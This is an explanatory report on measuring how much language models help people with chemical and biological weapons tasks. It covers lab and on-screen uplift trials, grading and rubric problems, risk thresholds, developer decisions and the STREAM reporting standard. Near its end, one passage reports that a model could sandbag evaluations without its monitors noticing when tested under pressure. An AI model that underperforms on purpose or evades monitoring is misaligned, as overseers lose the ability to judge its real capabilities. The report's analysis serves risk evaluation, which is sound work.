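| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Observed | 5.2% | 6.6% |

A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

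n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The constants give a 90% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level. With the planned rates, n is about 72, close to the 75 that Hong and colleagues aimed for. But detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 350 people in each group, or more than four times as many as took part.

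The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. The main result is therefore very weak evidence against a doubling, though it is decent evidence against a huge effect, such as novices succeeding routinely with a model's help.

The result also applies only to those models as those participants used them. Participants weren't allowed to study at home, and many made limited use of the tools they had; 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to a model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. On the other hand, the trial supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, so novices starting from nothing would probably do worse with or without a model.

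### Bad advice or unskilled hands

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people get from practice and can't easily learn from text. For example, you can't learn from a written recipe how dough feels when you have kneaded it enough. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which fits this explanation.

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found another explanation in the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks: the models often gave wrong advice.

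Before the hands-on part of one task, participants had to choose the right materials from a list. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right ones, but many of them had requested a mix of right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Because only 12 people completed the task, the count of 56 made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

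Rodriguez and colleagues recalculated the success rate using what people recorded in their last attempt. Of the 56 people, 33 had used the right materials, and 29 of those had also used a suitable method. The success rate was 41% among those 29 (12 people), compared with 21% among all 56. We can't know how the others would have done with better advice, since they may have been less careful in general. Still, the recalculation makes lack of manual skill a much less complete explanation for the failures.

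Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They suggest that a trial with newer models could show more uplift. That seems plausible to the extent that bad advice was the problem, but they are predicting this from the quality of answers, and only another trial would test it.

### Novices answering questions on a screen

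Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background worked on the written and multiple-choice questions for two months, alternating between using language models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each, with or without models.

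Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times as accurate overall, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Strictly speaking, 4.16 is a ratio of odds, where

odds = p / (1 − p)

and p is the probability of a correct answer. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. The distinction matters more when scores are higher. If novices had been right half the time without models, the same odds ratio would have taken them to 81%, or 1.6 times as accurate. And an accuracy of 17% still means getting more than four questions in five wrong, although many of the questions required picking every correct statement from a list.

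The improvement took novices past experts on three of the four sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On one of these, novices with models scored 0.41 and experts 0.31. But the experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the result doesn't show that novices with models would outperform experts who also had models, or who had more time.

Many of the novices' correct answers probably came straight from the models. Four-fifths of the people with models said they had received direct answers to key questions, and models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. The clearest exception was a set of short-answer questions on which novices with models outscored the best model working alone. However, Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on that set early because some participants had found questions from it online.

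The only set in which models didn't help was a long task for which both groups received the key published paper. People with models scored 0.53 and people without them 0.58, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues think providing the paper removed most of the models' advantage, since nobody had to search for it. This evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the task's instructions, but it fits the idea that uplift depends on what people already have.

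### How both findings can hold

Both trials used models from about the same time, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer models can't explain the difference in their results. Both also recruited novices. The trials differed most in what counted as success. Participants in the on-screen trial only had to answer correctly, while those in the laboratory trial also had to carry out the physical work.

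Suppose 90% of novices with a model find a good bread recipe, compared with 45% without one. If the task is to write down a good recipe, the model doubles the success rate, and even a small trial will show it. Now suppose they have to bake the loaf, and only one in ten of those with a good recipe succeeds, with or without a model. The success rates fall to 9% and 4.5%. The model still doubles the chance of success, but the gap has shrunk from 45 percentage points to 4.5, and a trial with 153 people would probably miss it.

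The ratio can also shrink. If people have eight weeks and can bake as many loaves as they like, some of those with a bad recipe will work out what's wrong with it. The model then saves people time but adds less to the number who eventually succeed. That would fit the trial by Hong and colleagues, where people with models grew cells sooner and got further through the tasks but completed the core tasks no more often than people without them.

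A good written answer therefore shows that one obstacle has become smaller. How much this raises the chance of physical success depends on the remaining obstacles, which a grader can't assess from the answer alone. The on-screen trial has the same limitation because its participants also produced only answers, so its factor of four shouldn't be applied to laboratory work. The laboratory result doesn't invalidate the on-screen one, though, because some harmful tasks may need little physical work, and the on-screen trial could be the better guide to those.

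### Trials need grading too

Hong and colleagues mostly used instruments to determine whether a task had succeeded, but someone still had to decide what counted as success. They lowered the threshold for one task after the trial had finished but before they knew which results belonged to which group. The recount by Rodriguez and colleagues halved the number of people judged to have got one step right, though no experiment was repeated.

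A trial in which participants write a plan depends on grading as much as a test of the model alone does. In a 2025 planning trial, Anthropic used groups of 8 to 10 people, and an outside firm scored their plans with a detailed rubric. Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic's trials that year found notable uplift and contributed to stricter safeguards for one model. But in groups this small, one or two unusually able participants can change the average substantially.

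In the Claude Mythos Preview trial, Anthropic asked PhD biologists with no background in weapons or defence to write a complete laboratory procedure in 16 hours. Graders used a 96-point rubric that also listed 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. This list lets graders identify a procedure that scores well but would not work, as long as its fatal error is one of the 18.

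| Who wrote the procedure | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |
| People with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| People with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| People with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |

People with Claude Mythos Preview also wrote significantly better procedures than six people with only the internet. But the best procedure in the Mythos Preview group still had two critical failures, and nobody produced a complete one. If the rubric is right, every procedure would have failed, so the success rate was zero with and without a model, and U would be zero divided by zero. The trial measured how much closer the model brought people to a working procedure. That is useful to know, but a procedure with two critical failures can fail just as completely as one with six.

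In the table, people did worse with Opus 4.6 than an earlier group did with the older Opus 4.5. The newer model may have been less helpful for this task, or the earlier group may have benefited from being able to spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. With ten people in each group, chance could also easily explain a difference of one failure. The 1.3-failure gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.5 calls for similar caution.

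Grading can also bias the estimate of uplift. Zhang and colleagues found that people with access to models wrote longer answers with more step-by-step lists. If graders favour long, well-organised plans, some of the measured uplift will come from the presentation. If a judge model gives higher scores to text from its own model family, that will look like uplift too. Hiding which group a plan came from doesn't solve this, because graders are responding to the writing. Measuring a physical result with an instrument, such as a cell counter, avoids this bias.

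### Trials with models released in 2026

Several exercises with newer models had no comparison group working without a model, so they don't measure uplift in the strict sense. Anthropic gave ten biologists with PhDs access to Claude Mythos Preview and up to 16 hours for a more open-ended planning task. Outside experts judged how much the model had helped and whether each plan would work, and no plan did well on both. The graders noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. Because everyone had the model, the graders had to imagine what the same people would have written without it.

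In June 2026, Anthropic ran a similar exercise for Claude Mythos 5 with five teams of three people. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the task, but every plan had critical gaps. Another trial that month did have a comparison group. Seven chemists with PhDs worked with the model and three worked with only the internet, and outside experts graded the results. Anthropic describes the uplift as significant but gives no scores for the two groups. Even with scores, the size of any uplift would be very uncertain, because the comparison group had only three people.

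Anthropic also used a harmless problem in plant science to test whether a model can make up for missing expertise. Six biologists, three of them specialists in the subject, each spent 16 hours working with an expert in using language models. Two of the three non-specialist teams outscored every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had removed the specialists' advantage.

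The evidence for that is thin. If specialist knowledge made no difference at all, two non-specialist teams would take the top two places one time in five:

(3 / 6) × (2 / 5) = 1 / 5

The result is roughly what one might expect if the specialists' advantage had disappeared, but with only six teams, luck could have hidden a moderate advantage. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, two specialist teams scored slightly higher than three non-specialist teams, but the graders still couldn't reliably tell which were which. Both exercises suggest that the specialists' advantage was small when everyone had a model. Neither included a team without one, so we don't know how large the advantage would otherwise have been. Seven of the nine participants who rated the second exercise said that they couldn't have completed it without the model, but nobody tested this.

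*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, on a harmless software problem. The researchers randomly gave people either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and eight working hours to make a program run faster. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older one achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Measuring the time taken to reach a given result allows a comparison even when nobody finishes the task. But no group worked without a model, so the pilot can't show whether either model sped people up or slowed them down compared with working alone.

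### Whether answer scores predict what people achieve

None of these trials tests whether a model's scores on graded answers predict how much the model helps people. Such a test would provide the most direct evidence for or against using rubric scoring or anchored comparison to estimate uplift.

This evidence is hard to get from a single trial, because it requires several models with different scores and a separate result for each. Participants in the laboratory trial could switch freely between models, so the trial gives one combined result for all the models. Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their strong scores on biology tests. The trial therefore shows that models can score highly and still produce no detectable uplift on a hard physical task. It does not show whether models with higher scores help more than models with lower ones.

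The on-screen trial allows a partial comparison, because Zhang and colleagues also tested models alone on some of the same questions. On one set of questions, models alone scored 0.49 and novices using models scored 0.25. On another, models alone averaged 0.41 and the novices scored the same. The novices did much worse on the first set than on the second, the opposite of what the models' scores would suggest. Most of these questions had fixed answers that a novice could copy, so the novices' scores should have followed the models' more closely than they would for a long procedure that someone has to carry out.

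In the Mythos Preview trial, by contrast, the model working alone averaged 4.0 critical failures and people using it averaged 4.3. Grading the model's own procedures would have given nearly the same number as the trial, at much lower cost. But the graders applied the same rubric to both, so a mistake in the rubric would affect both numbers. Their agreement also doesn't show whether anyone could have carried out the procedures. Anthropic warns that a significant gap would remain between even a procedure with a perfect score and successful laboratory work.

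AISI's laboratory trials of selected plans address part of that gap by testing whether a high-scoring plan works. They don't show whether the people who carried out the plans needed the model.

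## How developers use the scores when they judge risk

Developers have to decide how to release a model without knowing how well its scores predict what people could do with it. They usually compare each score with a threshold or a human baseline. They then weigh it alongside uplift trials and red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model and judge the result. Anthropic gave the experts' opinions more weight than the automated scores in its decision on Claude Mythos 5.1.

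### Thresholds and baselines

A developer's safety policy describes dangerous levels of capability in words. Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower level if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make known weapons. It reaches the higher level if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon.

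No test measures either of these directly, so the company also defines a "notable" score for each automated test. According to its September 2026 system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model), Claude Mythos 5.1 reached that score on most of the tests, including these:

| Test | Notable score | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long biology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
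| Illustrated questions about laboratory problems | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Computational design task | 75th percentile of 57 people | Above it |

The human baselines are easier to interpret than the 0.80 threshold because they show how people with known skills did on the same kind of problem. The model's score of 0.81 is also only 0.01 above the threshold. If the standard error were 0.02, a model whose true score was exactly 0.80 would get 0.81 or more about 31% of the time. Slightly generous grading could also raise a score from 0.80 to 0.81.

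Small changes to a test can even change how models rank. When Anthropic updated the illustrated test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and all four scores are far above the experts' average. But if a model scored near a threshold, a shift of that size could change whether it is judged to have crossed it.

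A baseline is also useful only if people and models took the same test. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example. OpenAI's system card for o3 used a version of the laboratory questions with one correct option each, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. On the harder version, where a model has to find every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement the easier version had hidden. The experts' 22.1% comes from the harder version, so comparing it with the models' 59% would exaggerate their lead over people.

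### Ruling a risk out and ruling it in

A test can be good at showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability but bad at showing that it has one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a multiple-choice test on which novices score 60%. Answering the questions is much easier than helping someone in a laboratory, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly can't give expert help. A model that scores above 60% might be able to, but the evaluators would need more tests to find out. In an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) also consider low scores reassuring and high scores ambiguous.

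The kind of grading error that matters depends on which of these the developer is trying to show. Suppose an evaluator will rule out useful baking help if a model's recipes score below 60, and the model gets 55. If the judge marks everything 10 points too low, the true score is 65 and the conclusion is wrong. Marking everything 10 points too high would make the true score 45, which strengthens the case for ruling out useful help.

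Errors that lower the score are dangerous when developers are trying to rule a risk out. They can come from refusals, rubrics that omit a workable method, and judges that are too strict. Errors that raise the score, such as rewarding length or overlooking a fatal mistake, matter most when developers are trying to rule a risk in. Some graders, such as the keyword rubric that Kaunismaa and colleagues tested, make both kinds of error.

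Noise makes both conclusions harder to reach. With the usual one-sided 95% margin, an evaluator can rule a risk out if

score + 1.645 × SE < threshold

and rule it in if

score − 1.645 × SE > threshold

where SE is the standard error. With a standard error of 2, the 55 becomes 58.3 at most, which is low enough to rule the risk out. With a standard error of 4 it becomes 61.6, and the evaluator can't conclude either way. The margin covers only noise, so a harsh judge could still make the result wrong.

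Ruling out a dangerous capability also requires that the model tried to do well on the evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on evaluations without its monitors detecting it. The tests were designed to push the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that Astra underperforms unprompted. But they do make a low score with no sign of sandbagging weaker evidence than it used to be.

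### When developers can't rule a risk out

Developers often apply safeguards without having shown that a model is dangerous. According to *ChatGPT agent*, the system card for a product that can act on a user's behalf, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as though it could. Anthropic finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether Claude Mythos 5.1 crosses the company's lower threshold, so it applies the safeguards for that threshold.

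Under this approach, the main harm from a score that is too high is that the developer adds safeguards it doesn't need, which can also inconvenience legitimate researchers. If the score is too low, the developer could leave out safeguards it needs.

"Can't rule out" can also be a temporary verdict. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, the company announced that, after internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. By the time it released the model in September 2026, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach that level.

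Anthropic's policy of February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card. Thresholds can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new chemical and biological weapons among the changes since the previous report.

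### Anthropic's decisions on Mythos 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic firmly concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 does not cross the higher threshold. The automated scores can't have been the reason, since the model exceeded the notable scores on both tests designed for that threshold. On one of them, its prediction score was above the 90th percentile of human participants. The company calls its automated tests necessary but not sufficient.

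The conclusion rests mainly on weaknesses people noticed while working with the model. The model rarely proposed new ideas, and it built on a user's weak plan instead of challenging it. It sometimes misrepresented the findings of published studies, and it presented guesses as reliable figures. Experts scored its help from 0 to 4 and the feasibility of the resulting plans from 0 to 3. They rated the plans as largely feasible, but no expert has yet given any of the company's models the top score for help, which represents the insight of a world-leading expert.

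The rubric for these ratings is very different from a list of twenty facts that a recipe must contain, because the grader has to decide what a typical specialist would know and how much time the model saved. The result is closer to an expert opinion expressed as a number.

The tests may also have underestimated the final model's abilities, which matters when they are used to rule a risk out. The experts mostly used an earlier, helpful-only version, which Anthropic suspects was somewhat worse in the respects that counted against it. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final model and kept its conclusion, but says it is modestly less confident because of this problem.

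Two months later, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not cross the higher threshold either. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the generally available Claude Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes several results from an exercise in which teams worked with the model on two scenarios:

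- Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5.
- Of 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model.
- No team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

The first two results suggest a lot of uplift. Sixteen hours is two working days, so the graders' estimate of 15 days without the model implies that the model made the work about seven and a half times as fast. But nobody did the task without the model, so both results are guesses. The feasibility score suggests less uplift. It is an absolute rating of the finished plan, and a plan that took two days instead of 15 may still not work.

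Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but describes the process as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes". Each model is a little better than the last, and he doubts that this approach would catch a sudden jump in advance. His worry seems justified as long as the main comparison is with the previous model, because small improvements can add up.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI also combines tests with expert judgement, as it did for Astra's cybersecurity rating. Its 2025 system card for o3 included long-form biology questions and an open-ended version of a multiple-choice test. McCaslin and colleagues cite that card as an example of grading by a judge model.

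Comparing scores across OpenAI's system cards is difficult. In the section on how Astra handles harmful requests, OpenAI warns that graders, data and policies change over time, so readers generally shouldn't compare the new scores with those in earlier cards. The same problem would affect dangerous-capability scores whenever a developer changes its judge model. OpenAI also corrected Astra's HealthBench scores nearly three weeks after publication because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

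Google DeepMind's June 2025 system card for Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on question sets rather than graded plans. It compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other studies, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One of the expert scores came from a harder version of the test, so the comparison was somewhat unfair to the experts. The model is long out of date, and Google's practice may have changed.

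### No decision based on anchored comparison

No published risk decision appears to rely on anchored comparison. The most detailed account of such a decision discussed here is the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's September 2026 system card. There, Anthropic uses fixed score thresholds, human baselines, expert ratings and, for one task, a comparison with an existing software tool. None of these involves a judge model grading an answer next to an anchor answer.

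One likely reason is that an anchored score has no obvious threshold. A developer could decide to act when a model reaches parity, but that would make sense only if the developer knew what people could do with the anchor answers. An expert baseline has a similar problem, though it describes a level of skill that people recognise.

Developers do ask whether a new model is more capable than the last one, and anchored scores would be better suited to that question. Anthropic's biology experts who had tested both models rated Claude Mythos 5.1 as equal to or below Claude Mythos 5, and the company used this to argue that little had changed. Those experts had to rely on their memory or notes of the older model, whereas anchor answers stay the same. Still, a measured improvement would not show whether the model had crossed a threshold.

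### An outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision

Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed that Claude Mythos 5.1 probably doesn't cross the higher threshold, but they objected that the decision depended too heavily on the subjective judgements of a few experts. There may have been fewer than ten in total, and only three rated the model's help with chemistry. The objection seems fair, because those three disagreed sharply.

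A small panel is especially weak evidence for ruling something out. Suppose a share p of all suitable experts would give the model the top mark. The chance that none of the n experts on a panel does so is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 63% of suitable experts would give the top mark, there is still about a 5% chance that no one on a panel of three gives it. With a panel of ten, the chance is about 5% when 26% of suitable experts would give it. So even if no one on a panel of ten gives the top mark, as many as a quarter of suitable experts might have done so. This assumes that the developer picked the panel at random, which is unlikely.

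The reviewers also thought one automated test might have underestimated the model. People had two to three hours for the computational design task, while the model had two hours of computing and a million tokens. Based on typical wages and the price of tokens, the reviewers estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources. They asked Anthropic to give the model a larger budget or show how its score changes with more computing.

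The reviewers' strongest criticism was about independent assessment. Anthropic had given outside groups access to a version of the model to assess other risks, but had disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risks. The reviewers wanted an outside assessor to see all the non-public evidence and publish its own conclusion. They also wanted more experts and new automated tests, because slow human evaluations may not keep up with faster releases.

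Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a reply. The exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2 had 32 participants, compared with five biologists in the equivalent exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1. This partly meets the request for larger studies, but more participants don't necessarily mean more expert graders, and they don't make the evaluation independent.

### What outsiders can't assess

Ho and Berg made a broader criticism in June 2025, after examining how eight AI companies tested for biological risk. Four had published nothing to show whether they ran such tests. The others relied heavily on question sets, which made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The question sets were well documented, but Ho and Berg found so little detail on most of the other tests, including the graded ones, that readers had to take the results on trust.

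Their main example is an uplift trial for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had said that a fivefold uplift would indicate significant additional risk. People with only the internet scored 25%, so a fivefold uplift would require a score of 125%, which is impossible if the scale stops at 100%. Anthropic hadn't published the range of possible scores, so readers couldn't tell whether the threshold could be reached.

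Ho and Berg accept that companies withhold some details to avoid helping attackers. But safety can't explain all the omissions, because knowing the range of a scale or the qualifications of the red-teamers wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. Reed and colleagues suggest that details of how evaluators got the best performance out of a model may also be commercially valuable. Ho and Berg also point out that companies have an incentive to under-report risks, because finding a danger leads to extra safeguards and delays.

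Their other objection was that written answers don't show whether someone has the manual skill to carry out a procedure or access to a suitable laboratory. Ho and Berg thought sceptics might be overstating the importance of manual skill, and that trials in real laboratories would be needed to settle the question. Hong and colleagues have since run a laboratory trial that addressed part of the question, but its results left a wide range of effects possible, and it didn't test access because participants were given a laboratory.

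Ho and Berg thought the evidence was too weak either to show that models could enable amateurs or to rule it out, so they considered Anthropic largely justified in adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

### What the STREAM standard asks for

STREAM is a checklist of 28 items that a system card should report about its chemical and biological tests. McCaslin and colleagues published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, companies and civil society. It covers automated tests and question sets, but not uplift trials or red-teaming.

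If a judge model did the grading, the developer should name the model and describe the rubric, the instructions and any changes to the model. For full credit, the developer must also give an example prompt, with sensitive parts removed if necessary, and say whether the model graded each answer several times and how the results were combined.

The developer must also disclose whether it checked the judge against human experts, against another judge model, or not at all. If it used experts, it should report their number and qualifications. To get full credit, it must report a measure of agreement, such as Cohen's kappa or a rank correlation, and say whether the check covered all the answers or only some. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, three microbiologists regrade a random 192 of 1,920 answers, and their grades correlate with the judge's at about 0.8 on average.

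When a score will be compared with a threshold, readers need to know whether the judge is too lenient or too strict on average, as well as how well its scores correlate with the experts' scores. Suppose experts give three recipes 5, 6 and 7 points, and the judge gives them 7, 8 and 9. The correlation is perfect, but if the pass mark is 7, the judge passes all three recipes and the experts pass only one.

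STREAM also measures only what developers disclose, not how good their tests are. A developer that never checked its judge can still get full credit on the item about checking it by briefly explaining why it didn't.

### How well published reports comply

Reed and colleagues, two of whom also led the work on STREAM, applied it to the system cards for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out before the standard existed, and the researchers picked them partly because they were unusually detailed. The best result for any single test in each card was as follows:

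| System card | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

The o3 card at least partly met only 8 of 22 criteria for its long-form biology questions. Totals like this don't show how often the developers had checked their judge models against experts.

The developers could improve a good deal by copying each other. Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted across the tests, 16 were partly or fully met by at least one card. But no card gave an example question, a full account of how the evaluators had prompted the model, or a concrete description of the results that would have changed the conclusion. Mowshowitz complained that nobody knows what number would have triggered the threshold for Claude Mythos 5.2, which suggests that such a description was still missing in November 2026.

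Reed and colleagues thought that reporting was becoming more detailed. In its September 2026 card, Anthropic does state its notable scores and acknowledge flaws in one of its automatic graders, but it refers readers to previous system cards for detailed descriptions of its older automated tests. STREAM gives no credit for information that appears only in another document, because readers should be able to find all the evidence for a decision in one place.
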